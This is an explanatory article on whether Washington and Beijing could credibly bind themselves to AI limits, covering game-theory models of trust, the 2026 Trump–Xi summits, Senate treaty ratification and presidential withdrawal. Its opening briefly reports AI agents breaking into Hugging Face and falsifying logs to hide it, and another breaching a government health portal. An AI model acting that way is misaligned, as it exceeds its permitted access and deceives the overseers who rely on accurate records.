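# Could the US and Chinese governments bind themselves and their companies to limits on AI?

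## What would a binding promise on AI require, and where do the two governments stand?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees it as a strategic advantage over the other. AI labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable models, have lately built agents, which are systems that act for long stretches without a person directing each step. Some of these agents have done damage. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described two cases from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on models from the US lab OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. American technology executives now say that avoiding the worst outcomes depends on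 some cooperation with China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Cooperation between the United States and China could include a restraint commitment, which is one government's promise to another to limit the development or use of some kind of AI. No higher authority could force either country to keep such a promise. A treaty is legally binding, but a rival deciding whether to hold back must judge whether the other country will still keep its promise once doing so becomes inconvenient.

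### The commitment problem

The US and China may end up racing on AI even if both governments would prefer that both sides hold back. Each has to give something up now in exchange for what the other does over the following years, and in that time the other country may get a new leader, a lab that ignores the rules or a secret project. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because neither can be sure the other will keep it. The problem is worse for AI than for tariffs, for example, because a government can restore a tariff in a week but can't recover the time it lost if it learns after two years that its rival never stopped training larger models.

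How bad the problem is depends on what the promise limits. One option is to limit compute, the processing power, and so the chips and electricity, used to train and run AI models. A ceiling on the compute used to train a single model is attractive because large data centers are hard to hide. But better methods get more out of the same chips, so a fixed ceiling becomes less restrictive over time.

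A limit on automated AI research would restrict the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. The aim would be to slow AI progress, but the research takes place on a lab's own machines, and outsiders would find it hard to tell from other computing without access to what those machines are running.

Governments could also ban models with particular dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 the US lab Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos Preview because of the cybersecurity risk. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including nearly 300 in Firefox, compared with roughly 20 found by an earlier Anthropic model. A ban on such capabilities needs agreed tests and somebody both sides trust to run them. Labs also often learn what a model can do only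 after training it, so the ban may apply only once the model already exists.

Rules on the military use of AI don't limit its development. An army could obey a rule that a person must approve every attack while labs in the same country trained ever more powerful models. Such a rule may still prevent a war that neither side wanted.

### When restraint pays

In a simple game-theory model, each government chooses either to hold back or to race. Its payoff is R if both hold back, T if it cheats by racing while the rival holds back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the rival cheats.

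| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains itself** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Government races** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint does at least as well when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). If R exceeds T, solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's compliance at which restraint is worth choosing:

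p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the payoffs in the table, p* = 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. A government that puts the chance of the other's compliance at 60 percent should therefore race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. The threshold rises with the harm a cheating rival can do. If S falls from 0 to −4 because a rival with a secret lead could dictate terms, p* rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. A limit would also reduce economic growth, which changes the payoffs by making restraint less attractive.

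All of this assumes that R is larger than T, meaning that a government would rather both sides held back than win by cheating. That may be true of a government that fears losing control of its own systems more than it values the lead, but many people in both capitals may see it differently. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that President Donald Trump said on November 20, 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins." (SI, for "super intelligence", has been the Trump administration's name for AI since September 2026. Elsewhere, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans.) Taken literally, the remark puts T above R. In that case, with P still above S, no value of p is high enough to make restraint the better choice in a single round. A government with these preferences would do better by not holding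 back, whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

Even then, restraint can hold if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose T is 5, the other payoffs stay the same, and each side restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, then races permanently. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to this one, including its doubt that there will be a next round. Always restraining itself is worth R / (1 − δ) to a government. Cheating is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), which here is 1/3, an easy condition to meet.

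Cooperation is harder to sustain if cheating stays hidden. If one side can cheat and collect T for k rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3, so for four rounds δ has to be at least 0.76. The value of repetition therefore depends on verification, which means using inspection, monitoring or intelligence to check whether a party is keeping an agreement. It also depends on later rounds mattering. If a single stretch of cheating produced a lead that the other side could never close, the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating.

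### Three places where a promise can break

The probability p hides several different worries. Even if the leaders who make a promise mean it, their successors may drop it. Persistence is the chance that the promise outlives the leaders who made it. Given that it does, the country's own companies may disobey, and enforcement is the chance that the government can make them obey. Given both, the state may have projects of its own that the promise never reaches. Completeness is the chance that no state project escapes it, including any covert state programme, a government AI project hidden from the other party. The probability of compliance is the product:

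p = persistence × enforcement × completeness

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.648, just under the threshold of 0.67. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for either country, but they show that a government could look reliable on every factor and still be too risky to trust. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.87 to reach the threshold. A small improvement can also be enough, since raising completeness from 0.8 to 0.83 lifts the product to 0.672.

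Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, which matters when the same cause affects more than one factor. A state with tight control over its labs may score well on enforcement, but that control could also make it easier to hide work inside them. In that case, completeness given strong enforcement is lower than completeness judged by itself. Washington and Beijing each need an estimate of p for the other, and each will revise its estimate as it watches the other's domestic politics.

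When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump meant this as a compliment and probably didn't intend to raise the issue of persistence, but a guarantee on those terms would last only while both men are in office.

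### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI moved up the agenda each time. Much of what they agreed is known only from American officials, so it is hard to confirm.

The series began in Beijing in mid-May, with the first visit by a US president since 2017. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which guardrails, he answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", Tech Times reported, and gave neither a mechanism nor a date. The official accounts were even less specific. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither government's summary of the talks explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according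 to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". Asia Times (2026) noted that Chinese state media and commentators later gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, doubted that the talks would achieve much. He told Tech Times' sources that in an earlier round under Biden, the American experts had wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese side had wanted to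 discuss export controls.

The two governments reached their firmest result of the year in September. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, though McGuire's account of the Biden years suggests that it was the first only under Trump. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of incidents. Xi then came to Washington, and on September 26 both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Because both announced it, neither has to rely on the other's account of what they agreed.

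The channel would carry warnings, but much about it was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Before either government could report such an incident, he said, it would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than a cap on compute, but it too depends on domestic enforcement. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

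At their Shenzhen meeting on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, the presidents went further in conversation than the record shows. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that no major military operation was to start without a person involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

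The Chinese account is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both versions, and only the American one contains the military rule. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary also left out any specific limit on military systems.

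Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, so a wider promise would be consistent with Beijing's past position. But only Washington has announced this one, so Beijing could easily disown it. Its meaning is also unsettled. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once, and Washington had not answered. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

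Trump made a broader claim at the White House on November 20, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observed that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a market-news site's article, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and is no clearer. The White House's summary of the Asia trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), issued the same day, opened with Trump's "America First agenda" and the billions he had secured.

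### Where each government stands on slowing down

None of these outcomes limits the development of AI. The incident channel deals with what happens after something goes wrong, the military understanding covers how AI is used, and the joint guardrails have no known content. The existing restrictions on compute are one-sided. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with that competition.

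In September, the US government refused to slow AI down. On the day he received Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports both the post and Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. Xi's statement neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace.

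A week earlier David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, had said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. Both claims that Beijing refuses came from Washington. That same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a defense conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, the Associated Press reported. But Cui no longer speaks for the government, and dialogue is much less than agreeing to limits.

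Sacks and Trump gave different reasons for refusing, so different things could change their minds. Sacks said, "We don't have trust and we can't verify." He thinks p, the chance of Chinese compliance, is too low or impossible to know. Inspections and better intelligence could partly address that concern. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything is about payoffs, which even perfect inspections would not address. He would have to come to value mutual restraint above victory, or expect to lose more in later rounds than he gained by cheating.

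His public position changed during 2026, from possible guardrails in May to none in September and joint ones in November. That leaves some room for an agreement, but three positions in about six months give little reason to expect the latest one to last. The next chance to define the guardrails is likely to be the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again.

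## Could an AI treaty win two-thirds of the US Senate?

If Trump and Xi define their guardrails in Miami, Trump will have to decide what legal form the US commitment takes. A treaty is the most demanding option because a president can ratify it, giving the country's final consent to be bound, only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so approval normally requires support from both parties. That support would make a treaty valuable to Beijing because it improves the chance that the United States will keep the commitment after the president who made it leaves office.

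### From signature to ratification

After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays with it from one two-year Congress to the next. If the committee reports the treaty but the full Senate hasn't finished considering it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee. A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore almost certainly be left to the Senate that meets in January 2027.

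On the floor, senators first consider the treaty's text, which they can amend by a simple majority, although the other country would then have to accept the change. They then take up a resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its consent. Senators can attach conditions to the resolution by a simple majority, but passing it takes two-thirds of those present and voting. Opponents can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it, but a treaty with 67 supporters already has those votes.

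By 2015 the Senate had never made its consent to an arms treaty depend on a change in the treaty's terms, and most of its conditions affected only American programs and policies, according to research summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* (2015).

The Senate's vote allows the president to ratify the treaty but doesn't oblige him to. He ratifies it by signing a formal instrument and exchanging it with the other side, and a later president may still withdraw.

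An AI treaty would also need Congress to pass a law to carry it out. Most nuclear treaties limited weapons that the government owned, so a president could comply by giving orders to the armed forces. AI labs are mostly private companies. If the United States promised that no American lab would train a model above a certain size, the law would have to impose that limit on the labs, set penalties and fund inspectors.

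The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and opens private chemical plants to international inspectors, shows how long Congress can take to pass the law that implements a treaty. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998. For those 18 months, the United States had accepted inspections of its companies but had no law to make them cooperate.

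### The voting record

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists the major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945, with the share of each party's senators who supported them. The table below gives the most important treaties from that list and adds the chemical weapons treaty, a multilateral agreement that is not on it.

| Treaty | Subject | Signed by | Senate vote | Republicans in favor |
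|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Nuclear tests above ground and under water | Kennedy (D), 1963 | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | Missile defenses | Nixon (R), 1972 | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II | Long-range nuclear weapons | Carter (D), 1979 | Never held | – |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Reagan (R), 1987 | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | George H. W. Bush (R), 1991 | 93–6 | 88% |
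| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | George H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 74–26 | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear tests | Clinton (D), 1996 | 48–51 | 7% |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Obama (D), 2010 | 71–26 | 32% |

The Senate rarely votes down arms control treaties, but that record overstates the chances of any particular treaty because presidents avoid votes they expect to lose. The United States signed around 20 arms control agreements in the 60 years to 2015, and the Senate voted down only one. The Federation of American Scientists noted three other occasions when the Senate held no vote on a treaty that it would probably have rejected. The United States renegotiated only one of the three, a 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, and the new talks delayed it by nearly 15 years. A delay that long would probably make the original limits in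 an AI treaty meaningless.

Since the Cold War, Republican support has fallen only for treaties that needed Senate approval under a Democratic president. When George W. Bush sent the Senate the Moscow Treaty, a 2002 agreement with Russia to reduce nuclear warheads, no senator voted against it.

The ABM Treaty was the easiest vote on the list, but the two senators who opposed it called it immoral to give up an available means of defending the population, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. That objection would probably come up again with an AI treaty, because a senator who expects AI to provide the best defense against other countries' AI could make the same argument.

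### What the hard cases cost

Clinton inherited the chemical weapons treaty from Bush and had to accept a resolution with 28 conditions to get it through a Republican Senate. Condition 10(C) requires the executive branch to report to Congress every year on whether other members are complying. The State Department was still filing these reports in April 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

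Another condition bars inspectors from sending chemical samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and Congress's implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These terms applied only to the United States, but other governments could claim the same exemptions. If senators let an American president keep inspectors out of a sensitive data center, Beijing would have good reason to demand the same right, and each side would find it harder to rule out secret projects by the other.

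President Clinton failed to win Senate approval of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. He needed 66 of the 99 votes cast and got 48. He never won over a leading Republican defense specialist, whose support might have brought in others. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect very small nuclear tests by other countries, and they feared that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. An AI treaty would face similar objections, since a rival might hide a training run while American labs fell behind.

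Obama did win a two-thirds majority for New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but it was expensive. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal. After Republicans gained seats that November, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. His officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl, whose lead many of his fellow Republicans were following, but Kyl still turned against the treaty. Obama kept his funding pledge and won the support of another Republican, Bob Corker. The treaty passed with six more votes than it needed.

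### Why hawkish presidents find approval easier

Kreps and colleagues wanted to explain the old claim that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for toughness can make peace more easily. Their formal model has a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a defense specialist in the Senate. The president and the specialist know whether the rival will keep the treaty, but the deciding senator doesn't.

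Suppose the United States spends a share m of its resources on its military and the rival spends a share n. Each American politician values the result at

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing over, multiplied by g, which is higher for more hawkish politicians. For example, if m is 0.25 and n is 0.10, a treaty that cuts both by a fifth lowers them to 0.20 and 0.08. If the rival cheats, n stays at 0.10.

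| | Hawk (g = 1.6) | Dove (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **No treaty** | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| **Treaty, rival complies** | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| **Treaty, rival cheats** | 1.87 | 1.40 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can treat his signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. A dovish president gains slightly even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators can't learn much from his signature and may reject a good treaty to guard against a bad one.

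The dovish president can solve this problem by winning the specialist's endorsement. If the specialist is a hawk, other senators can trust the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand much larger concessions to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. They usually take the form of more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

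To test the idea, they compared two pairs of agreements that were similar in content but made under presidents from different parties. In 1972, Nixon's agreements with the Soviet Union passed easily. He promised new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway."

Carter had a harder time with SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat, wanted defense spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, and Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter agreed to about 4 percent in December 1979 and seemed close to success, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and Carter withdrew the treaty. The second pair of treaties was Bush's Moscow Treaty, for which he had to concede almost nothing, and New START.

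The cases fit the model fairly well, but four cases are too few to show how large the effect is. Both Democrats also faced worse relations with Moscow than the Republicans they were compared with, which probably explains part of why they had to concede more to senators. Nunn's voting record put him slightly to the left of the deciding senator, so he wasn't quite the hawkish outsider the theory describes.

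Kreps and colleagues also warned that their argument may not apply to issues where many groups have money at stake, because a president would then have more people to satisfy. Few interest groups lobby on missile limits, and 83 percent of Americans in a December 2010 poll had heard little or nothing about New START. But AI companies already spend heavily on elections and would lobby hard on limits to their business.

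Trump refused in September to slow AI down, so his signature on a treaty seems likely to reassure hawks. It would reassure them less if they suspected he wanted a deal with Xi for the sake of trade or prestige. He may also be too hawkish to sign anything, since in the model a sufficiently hawkish president rejects every treaty the rival would accept.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a formal study of bargaining under electoral pressure, adds another reason for doubt. A hawk can more credibly threaten to walk away from talks, and so has better prospects of renegotiating after an election. If voters judge candidates by what they expect them to do next, that advantage can lead a hawk to turn down a deal that would benefit both countries now.

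Promising military spending to win senators' votes could cause trouble for an AI treaty. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, perhaps because a new bomber is easy to tell apart from the missiles that a treaty limits. The obvious offer to a hawkish senator today would be more money for military AI. Unless the treaty also covered military systems, that money would fund the projects that Beijing worries about.

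### The Senate that meets in January 2027

Democrats took nine seats from Republicans in the November election and will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, KSL (2026) reported after the last race was called. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. In the outgoing Senate, which has 47 Democrats, it would have needed at least 20 Republicans.

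Absences reduce the number of votes needed, because a treaty requires two-thirds of only the senators who vote. If four Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 64 votes, eight of them from Republicans. In a full Senate, 34 opponents can block it.

The eleven Republican votes needed are a quarter of the party's senators. If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the rate they supported New START, about 14 would vote for it and it would pass with 70 votes. If they supported it at the rate they supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, three would vote for it and it would fail with 59.

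Both of those treaties came from Democratic presidents, however, and this one would come from Trump. Republicans would have a reason to follow him, while Democrats would be tempted to deny him a victory. In the past, at least 98 percent of the Democrats who voted supported each treaty on Kreps and colleagues' list that a Republican president had signed. But the most recent of those treaties is more than 20 years old, and the parties have moved further apart since. Each Democrat who defects has to be replaced by a Republican, so ten defections would raise the number of Republicans needed to 21, almost half of the Republicans in the Senate.

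Democrats will also lead the Foreign Relations Committee, which can hold a treaty indefinitely, and their majority leader will decide when to bring one to the floor. Conditions need only a simple majority, so Democrats could attach one without Republican votes. They could, for example, demand that Trump first accept stricter regulation of AI at home. They would then need 11 Republicans to vote for the treaty with that condition attached. Barring vacancies, this party split should last until January 2029, when Trump leaves office.

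No AI treaty has yet come before the Senate, so nobody knows whether 11 Republicans would support one. Given the number of votes needed, approval is possible if Trump campaigns for a treaty and Democratic leaders want it to succeed, but very unlikely if either opposes it.

### Approval by ordinary legislation

A president can also make an executive agreement, an international agreement that doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and ask both houses of Congress to approve it by an ordinary law. Nixon did this in 1972 with the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the construction of long-range missile launchers for five years. He signed the ABM Treaty on the same day, but only that treaty went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. In a letter to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would serve only until the US and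 the Soviet Union had negotiated a fuller treaty.

Only two senators and seven members of the House voted against the agreement, and it took effect on October 3, just over four months after the signing. The main dispute was over an amendment by Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, who wanted any later treaty to give the two sides equal forces. The White House supported the amendment, which passed by 56 to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. So even a president with overwhelming support had to make a concession to hawks, although Nixon's was a promise about the next negotiation.

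This route has clear advantages for AI. A bill needs a majority in the House, which Democrats will also control, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. That reduces the number of Republican senators needed from 11 to four. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), a Rio Times article produced by an automated newsroom. But he would have no reason to veto approval of his own agreement. One law could approve the agreement and impose its limits on AI labs, whereas a treaty would need a separate law to impose them. A short term also suits AI, since any fixed ceiling on compute will need revision within a few years.

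Senators may resist losing their special role. When they approved New START in 2010, they stated in the resolution that presidents should make further arms reduction agreements only as treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). That is stricter than the law both houses have passed.

### Would AI count as an armament?

That law is the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. One provision, now section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars officials from using any statute to commit the United States to limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the president makes a treaty or Congress passes a further law. Congress added that phrase in 1994, which left the executive branch free to accept minor limits without a vote.

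Most AI models don't seem to be armaments. Companies build and sell them mainly for civilian work, and a cap on what those companies may train would not directly limit the armed forces. The same chapter of the U.S. Code gives this reading some support. Section 2576, on information for the State Department, lists armaments separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress considered them different things.

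The opposite argument is strongest for models with dangerous capabilities. A military hacking unit could use a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost as a weapon. The armed forces also buy their AI from commercial labs, so a cap on the labs would limit what the military can use.

The scope of the promise probably matters more than whether AI counts as an armament. The rule might not apply to a promise that covered only companies, but one that also covered the Pentagon's own projects would directly limit the armed forces, even if AI models aren't armaments. A more complete promise would be more valuable to Beijing but harder for a president to make without Congress.

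Presidents still have ways around the rule. It restricts what officials do under acts of Congress, so a president could claim to be acting on his constitutional powers alone. He could also argue that temporary limits are allowed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to respect their missile limits while they waited for approval at home, and the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* concluded that this did not violate the act. Nobody has tested either argument on AI.

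The easiest way around the Senate is a political commitment, a promise between governments that isn't binding in international law. The Congressional Research Service says such a commitment may not need any Senate action. Trump could announce one in Miami the same day he agreed it with Xi. But Beijing would have no evidence that anyone in Congress supported the promise, and American labs would have no legal duty to obey it.

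## What stops the next US president from abandoning an agreement?

Trump has to leave office in January 2029, so any limits on AI that he and Xi agree to in Miami would soon depend on his successor. American law does little to hold the next president to the agreement. Presidents have ended every kind of international commitment on their own authority, including treaties that two-thirds of the Senate approved, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this. A long notice period would give Beijing some protection, but Beijing would be safest if the next president also wanted to keep the agreement.

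### How each kind of agreement ends

International law determines when a country's obligations under an agreement end, and US law determines who in the US government may withdraw. A country can leave a binding agreement by following its exit clause or getting every party's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. If there is no exit clause but the parties meant to allow withdrawal, a country has to give 12 months' notice. A serious breach by the other side can also justify leaving. These rules don't cover political commitments, which either side can drop at any time.

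| Form | When the duty to the other country ends | Who decides in Washington | What remains in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political commitment** | At any time | The president | Usually nothing |
| **Executive agreement made by the president alone** | After any notice period | The president | Usually nothing |
| **Agreement approved by statute** | After any notice period | Disputed, though presidents have acted alone | The statute, until Congress repeals it |
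| **Treaty** | After any notice period | The president in practice, disputed if Congress forbids it | Any law that carries out the treaty |

Lawyers disagree most about agreements that Congress approves after the president has made them, as it did with Nixon's 1972 missile freeze. Klehm's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (2020) reports that in 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president could lawfully withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress had approved by statute. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding on itself. The office reasoned that a president who carries out an agreement may also carry out its exit clause, according to *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal*, Brookings' summary of a July 2026 meeting of lawyers and congressional staff.

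A president can't repeal a statute, however. If Congress wrote an agreement's limits into law, American labs would normally still have to obey them after a president left the agreement. But the laws that carry out several trade agreements lapse automatically on the day the agreement ends, and if Congress wrote an AI law the same way, the limits would end with the agreement.

### Goldwater v. Carter

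The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In the 19th century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in decisions to leave. President William McKinley ended part of a trade treaty alone in 1899, and over the following decades it became normal for presidents to end treaties alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

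The leading court case began when President Carter announced that he would end the US defense treaty with Taiwan. Beijing had demanded this as a condition of diplomatic relations. Nine senators and 16 members of the House, led by Senator Barry Goldwater, sued to stop him. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses. The appeals court reversed that ruling, partly because the treaty's exit clause put no conditions on its use.

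In *Goldwater v. Carter* (December 1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that view but thought the lawsuit premature, because neither house had formally opposed Carter. If Congress chose not to confront the president, he wrote, "it is not our task to do so." Powell thought the Court would have had a duty to decide if Congress had confronted Carter.

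Lower courts have since followed the four justices. When 32 members of the House challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a district judge dismissed the case. Wachtel concluded that there was still virtually no controlling precedent on whether a president may end a treaty alone.

Some scholars want a stricter rule. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in ending agreements it helped to make, and even in leaving the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, neither of which it had approved. At the Brookings meeting, one participant expected the Supreme Court to reject a general rule that the US must leave an agreement by the same process it used to join, but to be more receptive if Congress had passed a law forbidding the withdrawal.

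### Five agreements that presidents left

| Agreement | Form | Notice | Main reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty**, left 2002 | Treaty | Six months | New missile threats | Russia abandoned START II |
| **Iran nuclear deal**, left 2018 | Political commitment | None | Weak terms | Iran exceeded the deal's limits |
| **INF Treaty**, left 2019 | Treaty | Six months | Russian breach | US tested a formerly banned missile |
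| **Open Skies**, left 2020 | Treaty | Six months | Russian breach | Russia left in 2021 |
| **Paris Agreement**, left 2020 and 2026 | Executive agreement | One year | Economic cost | US rejoined in 2021, then left again |

Bush argued that the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from building defenses against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. He didn't accuse Russia of breaking it. Russia responded to the US withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

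The Iran deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, was easier to leave. Congress had imposed some of the American sanctions by statute, and presidents suspended them with waivers lasting between 120 days and a year. A president could therefore end the American side of the bargain just by letting the waivers expire. In May 2018 Trump announced that the US was leaving the deal and ordered federal agencies to restore the sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2023).

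Trump had accused Iran of some violations, but he objected mainly to the terms, particularly the expiry dates on some limits and the lack of any limit on missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the deal's limit was 3.67 percent. China was a party to the deal, so it has already seen a US president abandon an agreement it helped negotiate.

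The case for leaving the INF Treaty was stronger. In 2014 Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and Trump's administration reached the same conclusion before he withdrew. But Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. A US-China agreement on AI could run into the same problem if labs in a third country caught up.

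Trump also cited Russian violations when he withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. He said there was "a very good chance we'll make a new agreement", while members of both parties in Congress objected to the withdrawal (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*). His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance (statement reprinted by the European Leadership Network, 2020). The United States did not reconsider, and no new agreement followed.

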